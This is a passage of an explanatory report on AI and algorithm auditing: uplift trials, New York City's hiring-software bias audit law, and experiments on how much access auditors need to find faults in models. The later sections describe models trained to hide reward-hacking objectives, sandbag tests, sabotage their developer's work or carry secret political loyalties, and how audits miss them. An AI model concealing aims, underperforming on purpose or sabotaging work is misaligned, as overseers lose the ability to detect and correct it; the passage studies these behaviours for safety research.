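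Finally, the harm depends on how fast defenders respond. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not installed it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the time between a fix's publication and its installation the "patch gap". Suppose a hospital installs fixes after 30 days. If attackers need 60 days to write an exploit, the hospital is safe from that flaw. If AI cuts this to 35 days, the hospital is still safe, but if AI cuts it to five, the hospital is exposed for 25 days. A large improvement in a model may therefore do no harm until attackers can write exploits faster than defenders install fixes. Finding flaws faster can even hurt slow organisations, because each published fix gives attackers another chance to write an exploit before the fix is installed.

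### A trial of what people gain from AI

Researchers can measure part of what attackers lack with the same kind of trial they use to study AI and productivity. They compare the performance of people who have the AI with that of people who don't, and call the difference "uplift". The hacking tests described above had no comparison group, and the engineers' overnight exploits are only anecdotes.

Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind in biology. It gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no expertise in weapons, 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Six had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6, and 12 had a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and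 did significantly better than the internet-only group. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as a notable ability.

The trial shows that the model improved what trained biologists could write, which testing the model alone could not show. None of the participants were novices, so the trial does not show what a novice could do. Participants also did not have to carry out the protocol, which Anthropic stresses would be difficult even for experts. The gap between a test and real harm is narrower in hacking, where the model can carry out much of the attack itself. AISI could measure uplift in hacking by having beginners and experts attack a simulated network, half of them with the model and half without, and comparing how far each group got.

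## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software

Anthropic chose to let outsiders test Claude Mythos Preview, but New York City requires employers to have some of their hiring software audited. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly outside audit of programs that score, rank or screen job applicants. It was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. The programs are far simpler than Mythos Preview and the auditors only have to calculate some ratios, so the law is a test of how well mandatory audits work when the measurement looks easy.

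### What the law requires

The law covers a tool that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to make predictions about candidates or sort them into groups, and that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that screening counts as well as the final decision. A program that rejects half the applicants before a recruiter sees them therefore needs an audit, but one that searches a database for people to invite to apply does not, because those people have not applied yet.

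An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

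Employers that break these rules face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that the law doesn't say whether violations are counted per tool, per job advert or per applicant, so nobody knows how large a fine could get. They also note that employers don't have to offer a human alternative unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant. An applicant who distrusts the software may therefore have to apply elsewhere.

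Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If an audit finds that a tool picks men twice as often as women, the law still lets the employer publish the result and keep using the tool. Other laws ban discrimination, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints. The drafters of Local Law 144 relied mainly on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid employers with bad results and employers to buy fairer software.

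### Selection rates, impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Auditors calculate these ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is:

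0.4/0.5 = 0.8

This is exactly the threshold that US agencies have traditionally used. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. The rule is only a rough guide, because an employer can still lose a discrimination case with a higher ratio, and one with a lower ratio may be able to show that the test is necessary for the job.

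With so few applicants, chance has a large effect on the ratio. The usual 95% range for the women's ratio in this example runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the results are consistent with either a serious disadvantage for women or none at all. The city has set no specific standard for statistical significance.

Missing information adds to the uncertainty. Suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate the possible range by assuming that everyone with missing information belongs to the group in question. At worst for the women, the software rejected all 20, and at best it selected all 20:

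Lowest selection rate: 40/(100 + 20) = 0.33, for an impact ratio of 0.33/0.5 = 0.67

Highest selection rate: (40 + 20)/(100 + 20) = 0.5, for an impact ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1

The calculation leaves out only one applicant in 11, but including the missing applicants could change the published ratio of 0.8 enough to show either a clear breach of the four-fifths rule or perfect equality. This range assumes that the men's selection rate stays at 0.5. If some of the 20 missing applicants were men, either end of the range would move by less than 0.01.

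The law uses a different measure for tools that give each applicant a score. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median. But employers rarely want the entire top half of the applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.33. An auditor who followed the rules exactly would still miss this disparity.

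An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers in Wright and colleagues' study omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly ratios for Indigenous groups. The law also doesn't require any figures on age or disability.

### How employers can avoid the law

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases hiring 40% on the software's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a written test therefore needs an audit. If it raises the interview's weight to 41% and lowers the test's to 19%, it no longer needs one, although it uses the same software and still gives the score a weight of 40%. The audit requirement can therefore depend on the weights the employer really uses,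 which only the employer knows.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, traced this wording partly to lobbying. They read the 46 public comments from the final round of rule-making and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Civil-society groups had warned that the phrase would let employers exempt themselves, while industry groups wanted to keep it. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had pushed for the narrower definition.

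To test what job seekers could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students found and wrote to the employers, ending up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

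The study can't establish whether the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer without a report might not use the kind of software the law covers, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It might also have commissioned an audit without publishing the result, or posted the report where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has violated the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

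The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old, so the share might have been different among other employers or later. But Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some Fortune 500 companies don't hire in New York, but an industry report had found that over 98% of them used applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

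### Why employers may not publish

The city keeps no central register of audits. Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per search, often without finding anything. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting reports. Some employers or auditors posted each new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. A central register with permanent copies would solve both problems cheaply, and the researchers in all three studies recommended a shared repository.

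An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and Local Law 144 doesn't protect it from one. If the city fined an employer the maximum for one violation a day, publishing nothing would cost $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise the employer to risk the fine. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas before the Cornell study began. It didn't answer the researchers' questions, and may have stopped using the software in New York.

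The legal risk has changed since these studies. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also removed its guidance on AI in hiring that year. Federal discrimination law still applies (Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI*, 2026). In December 2025 New York Governor Hochul signed an amendment to state law that expressly lets people base employment claims on unequal outcomes, which state courts had already largely allowed (National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). A low published ratio is therefore now less likely to lead to action by a federal agency, but a worker can still use it when suing under state law.

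Selective publication would make hiring software look fairer than it is. The Cornell study found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, and suggested that employers might be withholding bad results. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each of the 13 distinct reports in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios. If nine low ratios fell at random among those reports, about half of the reports would contain at least one. The small number of low ratios is therefore weaker evidence of selective publication than it first appears. The auditors' accounts of their clients are stronger evidence.

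When an auditor calculates dozens of ratios, some for very small groups, a few may fall below 0.8 by chance, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with low ratios, the disadvantaged group was non-White and the comparison group was White.

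### The data behind the ratios

Gerchick and colleagues compiled every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 into a single dataset of 116 audits from 44 reports. About 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several reports the people with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Using the calculation shown earlier, the researchers found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

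That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group. If they have the same mix of sexes and races as the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%. This milder assumption may be wrong, because people who expect discrimination may be more reluctant to state their race. Even 28% is too high to treat the published ratios as settled.

Auditors are supposed to use records of how the tool treated real applicants. They may use test data instead when there are too few records, and the city sets no requirements for how they create it. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In some cases, the auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. With enough invented applicants, about half of every group will score above the median and every ratio will be close to 1, whatever the real software does. Another auditor's test data gave every group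 exactly the same selection rate.

Real data can mislead too, because the rules let auditors pool records from several employers. Suppose ten companies use the same tool and have equal numbers of male and female applicants. Nine of them select half of the men and half of the women, but the tenth sets a different cut-off score and selects half of the men and a quarter of the women. The tenth company's own ratio is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.95. The tenth company can publish the pooled ratio as long as it contributed its data to the pool or is using the tool for the first time.

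Gerchick and colleagues found several apparent cases of employers posting shared audit results. Audit reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington contained many of the same figures for tools made by HireVue, and probably drew on the same analysis. The rules may well allow this, but a job applicant reading JetBlue's report couldn't tell how many of the people it covered had applied to JetBlue.

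Interviews by Groves and colleagues help explain why the data were so poor. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but the vendors that build and run the tools often hold the records. Some vendors refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements, so auditors had to negotiate for access. Some employers had never collected applicants' race or sex, and a few argued that their software therefore couldn't be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Auditors sometimes guessed race or sex from people's names, although the city forbids this.

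One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of a client's data that gave excellent results. The city has no list of approved auditors and doesn't test auditors' competence, but it bars anyone who works for the employer or vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or has a financial interest in either company. Interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor could also advise the client on fixing problems. American law restricts this in financial auditing, because an auditor who sells advice has a reason to keep the client happy. In some early audits of hiring software, the auditor was another department of the same employer, which falls short of the independence the city requires.

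The law doesn't stop companies from presenting an audit's calculations as showing that their software is free of bias, and some companies made strong claims based on these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green.

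### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). For the review, the Comptroller's office interviewed officials, checked the department's records and made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline.

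*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, reports that only three of 12 test calls about hiring software reached the department. A helpline worker told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The post also reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. Twelve calls are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but they show that the low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

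The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and produced the matching HireVue reports. The city had written a workbook for such checks and had technical experts in another office, but the department used neither when it reached its decisions.

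The 17 findings are potential violations that the city has not confirmed. They also can't show how many employers break the law overall, because the city checked only employers that had at least tried to comply. To find the 32 companies, it relied on lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate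 all 17 potential violations.

These refusals matter more than the promises because applicants can complain only if they know that software assessed them, and an employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply won't send the notice that would tell them. Fixing the helpline will not bring in complaints about those employers, so the department would have to ask employers directly what software they use and how much weight they give it.

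The department is now better equipped to do so. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took it over early in 2026. In September he announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The mayor also plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of about 450. In the autumn the department warned companies against using algorithms in ways that might harm consumers or workers, and in October it proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer law by blaming their technology. Its biggest result so far, a $131.5 million settlement that DoorDash agreed to in September, concerns delivery workers' pay rather than hiring software.

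City lawmakers also proposed a bill in May that would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online portal for complaints (Hoodline, 2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. The proposed POWER Act would let individuals and workers sue companies over unfair or unlawful practices (Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda*, 2026). Depending on its final wording, it might let job applicants, who have no right to sue under Local Law 144, go to court without waiting for the department.

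More staff and more lawsuits would help with employers that ignore the law or publish careless audits, but would do little about the other problems. An employer that gives an interview slightly more weight than the software would still be exempt, and an auditor who followed the rules exactly would still compare scores with the median.

Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions (National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026)). The ban avoids the largest gap in New York's law, because an employer in Illinois can't make a biased tool acceptable by publishing its results. But someone still has to measure the effect, and Illinois has the same problems with missing data and small samples as New York.

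### Employers that measured for the first time

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it made some employers look at their hiring figures. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief. They first insisted they must have supplied the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Another auditor said some clients held back data until the first results suggested a problem, then gave full access. Several interviewees used the audit to persuade clients to keep better records or train their staff, which may do more good than the published ratios.

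Another interviewee called the law "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. The comparison has some merit, because nobody had much experience of compulsory algorithm audits before 2023. Legislators can now see that they need a register, rules for test data and a definition that doesn't depend on what employers say about their own decisions. Wright and colleagues were highly critical of the law, but thought its main benefit might be to make employers consider whether they needed the software.

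The evidence for these benefits is thin. It comes mostly from auditors, who earn money from the law, and nobody has counted how many employers changed a tool because of an audit. At least one employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. That removes any bias the software introduced, but the people who now read the applications may be more or less biased than the software was, and the law doesn't require anyone to calculate impact ratios for their decisions.

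## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

New York's auditors struggled to get records of job applicants, but they could do their calculations without looking inside the software. Auditors of large AI models often want to look inside, and companies resist because outsiders might leak trade secrets or private information. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even ordinary customer access carries some of this risk, since people have used it to extract training data and to train rival models.

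According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside testers at the start of 2026 could only put questions to a model, and only if its developer agreed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with white-box access. A few evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but people still disagree about how much access others should get. Experiments can help settle this, because researchers can plant a known fault in a model and see what access an auditor needs to find it.

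### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only ask the model questions may find faults but can't rule them out, because there are too many possible questions to try. A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying faults. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer.

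White-box access allows stronger tests. Auditors can use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can train the model further, which sometimes brings back an ability that the company thought it had removed. They may also find evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics can only compare a limited number of answers with black-box access. White-box access also lets them train classifiers to distinguish conservative from liberal users by the model's activations. If none of the classifiers can, the model probably has nothing to base the pandering on, although a better classifier might still find a difference.

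Casper and colleagues also thought companies could give this access without handing over the weights. Auditors could run their analyses remotely on the company's servers or work in a secure room on site, much as nuclear inspectors visit power plants. Confidentiality agreements would cover what they learned, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knows how to build a remote interface that is both flexible and secure. Companies had lobbied for auditors to have less access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

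*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. This access shows how the system behaves in practice, works for any kind of model and exposes fewer secrets than fuller access. The paper's position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, since the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one. Neither paper measured how much more auditors find with more access.

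### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden fault and another group tries to find it. Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran one in 2025, in which they trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only black-box access.

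The result fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams are not much evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, that team would still be the black-box team a quarter of the time. The game also can't separate the effect of access to the weights from the effect of access to the training data.

People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoided this problem in July 2025 by having AI agents play it repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling many agents' findings raised the success rate to 42%. The agents needed both a tool for searching the training data and interpretability tools, which translate a model's activations into concepts that people can read. In one run,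 an agent used an interpretability tool and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

The British AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic then set auditors a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The auditors had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they performed worse on tests than they could. Two were, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits. In the first phase, the auditors could question the models and study their activations. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours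 and could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, where random guessing would average two and a half.

The auditors' tools for reading activations detected one sandbagger, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors didn't know which warnings to trust. Training was more useful, because training on a single correct example of the test task restored every sandbagger's full performance. Some harmless models improved too, so the auditors couldn't reliably identify the sandbaggers this way. But an evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Training the model before the test would be enough, though ordinary black-box access doesn't allow that.

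Auditors need much less access when a model doesn't hide its faults. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, without training them to evade an audit. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with these models and two harmless ones. A human auditor who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the conversations that revealed sabotage were hard to spot among thousands of others. The other two saboteurs would probably have passed if nobody had read the transcripts.

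Black-box tests can miss hidden behaviour that appears only rarely. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied models that secretly favoured one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Auditors using black-box tests found nothing unless they already knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, no standard set of questions exposed the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out the suspicious examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. These results support giving auditors access to training data. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, so their study does not show whether access to the weights would also help.

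### Comparing tools on 56 models

Each of these games used only a handful of models, so a tool may have succeeded or failed because of quirks in those few. To compare tools more systematically, Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or making up citations. They used two methods to plant the behaviours and two to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

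With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box tools that used a second AI system to write many varied prompts for the agent. One of them, which had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58%. White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. The worst one cut the overall rate to 22.3% because it made models falsely report faults, and the agent then followed these false leads.

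The best black-box tools went beyond what a customer can normally do, so this result contradicts Casper and colleagues less than it first appears to. Some tools wrote the first words of the model's answer, or had the model write the user's next message. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also count such methods as black-box, but note that standard access doesn't include all of them. A company could offer these methods without revealing anything about the model's internals. AuditBench's agent also couldn't search the training data or train the model, which were two of the most useful resources in the earlier games.

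How much the extra access helped also depended on the agent's skill. In some runs, the agent could have the model continue raw text but had to write the prompts itself, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the option. Interpretability tools sometimes identified the right subject, such as programming tests, but the agent still failed to work out what the model was doing with the tests. A more capable agent or a human expert might have got more out of the white-box tools.

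The way researchers build a test model also affects which tools seem to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model, for example by making it repeat itself in ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 published test models with a gentler method and tested them with the logit lens, a white-box tool that shows which words a model rates most likely partway through its calculation. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the better the logit lens tended to become at exposing the planted rule. Some other training methods left obvious traces in the activations, which makes white-box tools look better than they are. Results in AuditBench also varied widely with the type of test model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest.

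### Varying access, data and compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho thought the dispute over access had neglected the data and computing power that auditors also need. (Cen had co-written the 2024 defence of black-box access.) If auditors could make up for limited access by asking more questions, the two sides would have something to negotiate.

To find out, the researchers simulated audits with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the auditor's job. They varied three resources:

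- Access started with the model's final answer alone. The next level added its raw score or the probabilities it gave to its words, and later levels added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. (Hidden layers are the intermediate stages of a model's calculation.)
- Data meant the number of queries, or questions put to the model.
- Compute meant the number of parameters in the probe, so a bigger probe could learn more complicated patterns.

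They trained 64 probes for each combination of the three, using different random choices each time, and measured how well the probes did on cases left out of training.

A graph can show the results with, for example, the auditor's level of access on one axis and the number of queries on the other. Each contour line joins all the combinations that give the same audit quality. An auditor can trade one resource for the other where the line slopes, but extra queries don't improve the audit where it runs parallel to the query axis.

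In the lie-detection task, a probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With 3,000 conversations and only the text of the replies, the largest probes averaged 0.86. When they also had the probabilities the model gave to its words, they reached that score with between 560 and 1,000 conversations. The two combinations are on the same level curve, so a company that withheld the probabilities could compensate by supplying three to five times as many conversations.

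### Estimating a fairness gap

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data and gave them gaps of different sizes. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others. For each estimate, the probe received a classifier's answers to between 4 and 100 queries, split evenly between the two groups.

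Data and compute mattered more than depth of access. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is a fact about the model's outputs, which the auditor already has. The difficulty is measuring the two groups' averages precisely. If a model approves about half of each group and the auditor simply compares the two averages, the standard error is 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group and one point with 5,000. There is little reason for a law that requires only this kind of audit, like New York's, to require access to a model's weights.

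### Detecting substituted answers

That conclusion assumes the company reports its model's real answers. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes gave the model's answer to a different query. For example, a lender whose model rejected a woman might send the auditor the model's answer for a similar applicant it had accepted. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this task and chose substitute queries that were hard to spot, each close to the original but with the opposite answer at about the same confidence.

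The probe did no better than guessing when it saw only the final answer, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A single yes or no doesn't show which applicant it belongs to. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps more information about the applicant. Together these gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is far from reliable, though it includes audits with very few queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

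The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a side experiment, the researchers used the closest applicant with the opposite answer as the substitute, without matching the confidence. These substitutes tended to be borderline cases, and an auditor could catch nearly all of them from the raw score alone.

Together, the first two results show a problem with relying on black-box audits of fairness. An auditor can measure a gap from outputs alone, but those outputs may be false, and in this experiment the auditor could not detect that without more access. An auditor who could run the model independently could check more easily than with any probe, by entering the same query and seeing whether the answer matched.

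### Detecting lies

The third task used four full-sized language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each model had answered whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. It answered under a hidden instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model got the same statement right under neutral conditions. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. It learned from 100 to 3,000 labelled conversations per model.

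Access mattered most here too, but nearly all the benefit came from the first hidden layer the probe could use, the one nearest the output. That layer added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data did not make up for lacking the first layer. A probe with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with a single hidden layer and only 100 conversations scored 0.92. With that layer and 3,000 conversations, the probe scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

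Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers clearly kept improving the score. A rule that set the required access based on tests of Gemma could therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

The researchers then tested the same probes on other kinds of lies. In one kind, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a question about dangerous knowledge, and the model either chose a wrong answer or falsely claimed not to know. In another, the model described its own character falsely. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. The table shows the results for probes trained on 3,000 conversations.

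| Kind of lie | Model | Reply text only | All hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a wrong answer | Llama | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Chooses a wrong answer | Mistral | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Chooses a wrong answer | Qwen | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Claims not to know | Llama | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Claims not to know | Mistral | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Claims not to know | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Misdescribes itself | Llama | 0.73 | 0.81 |
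| Misdescribes itself | Gemma | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Probes with full access outscored those given only the reply text in every row, sometimes by a lot. But when Llama and Mistral chose wrong answers, the probes did best with intermediate access, which gave them word probabilities but no hidden layers. They scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.56 for Mistral, and adding the hidden layers lowered both scores to chance. When probes used hidden layers, more training data tended to lower their scores slightly on unfamiliar lies, although it helped with some combinations of model and lie.

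Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model has been told to lie. Hidden layers contain a lot of information about that instruction, so a probe with more access and more examples can get better at detecting the instruction without getting better at detecting lies in general. An auditor looking for deception that nobody asked for could easily mistake a high score on instructed lies for proof that the probe works.

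### What a real auditor would lack

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and 56 hidden neurons each. The fairness result probably holds for larger models, because it follows from how averages work. It is much less clear that the first hidden layer of a large language model would help expose a substituted answer. The lie-detection task used models of realistic size but covered only one type of audit.

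A bigger problem is that all the probes were trained on cases with known answers. Those for detecting substitutions were trained on about 1,050 similar classifiers, with honest and false answers marked, and no auditor could train a thousand versions of a leading language model for this purpose. Those for detecting lies needed labelled lies from the same model, but an auditor who suspects an unknown hidden aim has no examples of it. The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 is therefore a better guide to real audits than the higher score. Goyal and colleagues say their method is meant for researchers in controlled settings, who would pass on the general lessons to auditors and regulators.

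Their level curves also show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, chosen by its score on the test cases themselves, so the audits look somewhat better than a typical one would. For Mistral's replies, one probe averaged 0.78 over its runs but reached 0.81 in the best. But the curves may also understate what an auditor could do, since a better method could get more out of the same resources. They don't cover access to weights or training data, or being able to choose each question based on the last answer. The auditing games suggest that some of these matter a great deal.

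In all of these experiments, someone knew the right answer and could tell the auditors what they had missed. Sheshadri and colleagues add that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. If the auditors of a real model find nothing, they can't tell from that alone whether the model is sound or their tools have failed. Before relying on that result, they would need to plant faults in copies of the model and check that they can find them.

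## Assessing misalignment risk inside four AI companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. Unlike the auditors in the experiments, it had no planted faults to find. It wanted to know whether those agents could cause serious harm through misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

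### What the companies supplied

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each company also shared unpublished information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which unpublished facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

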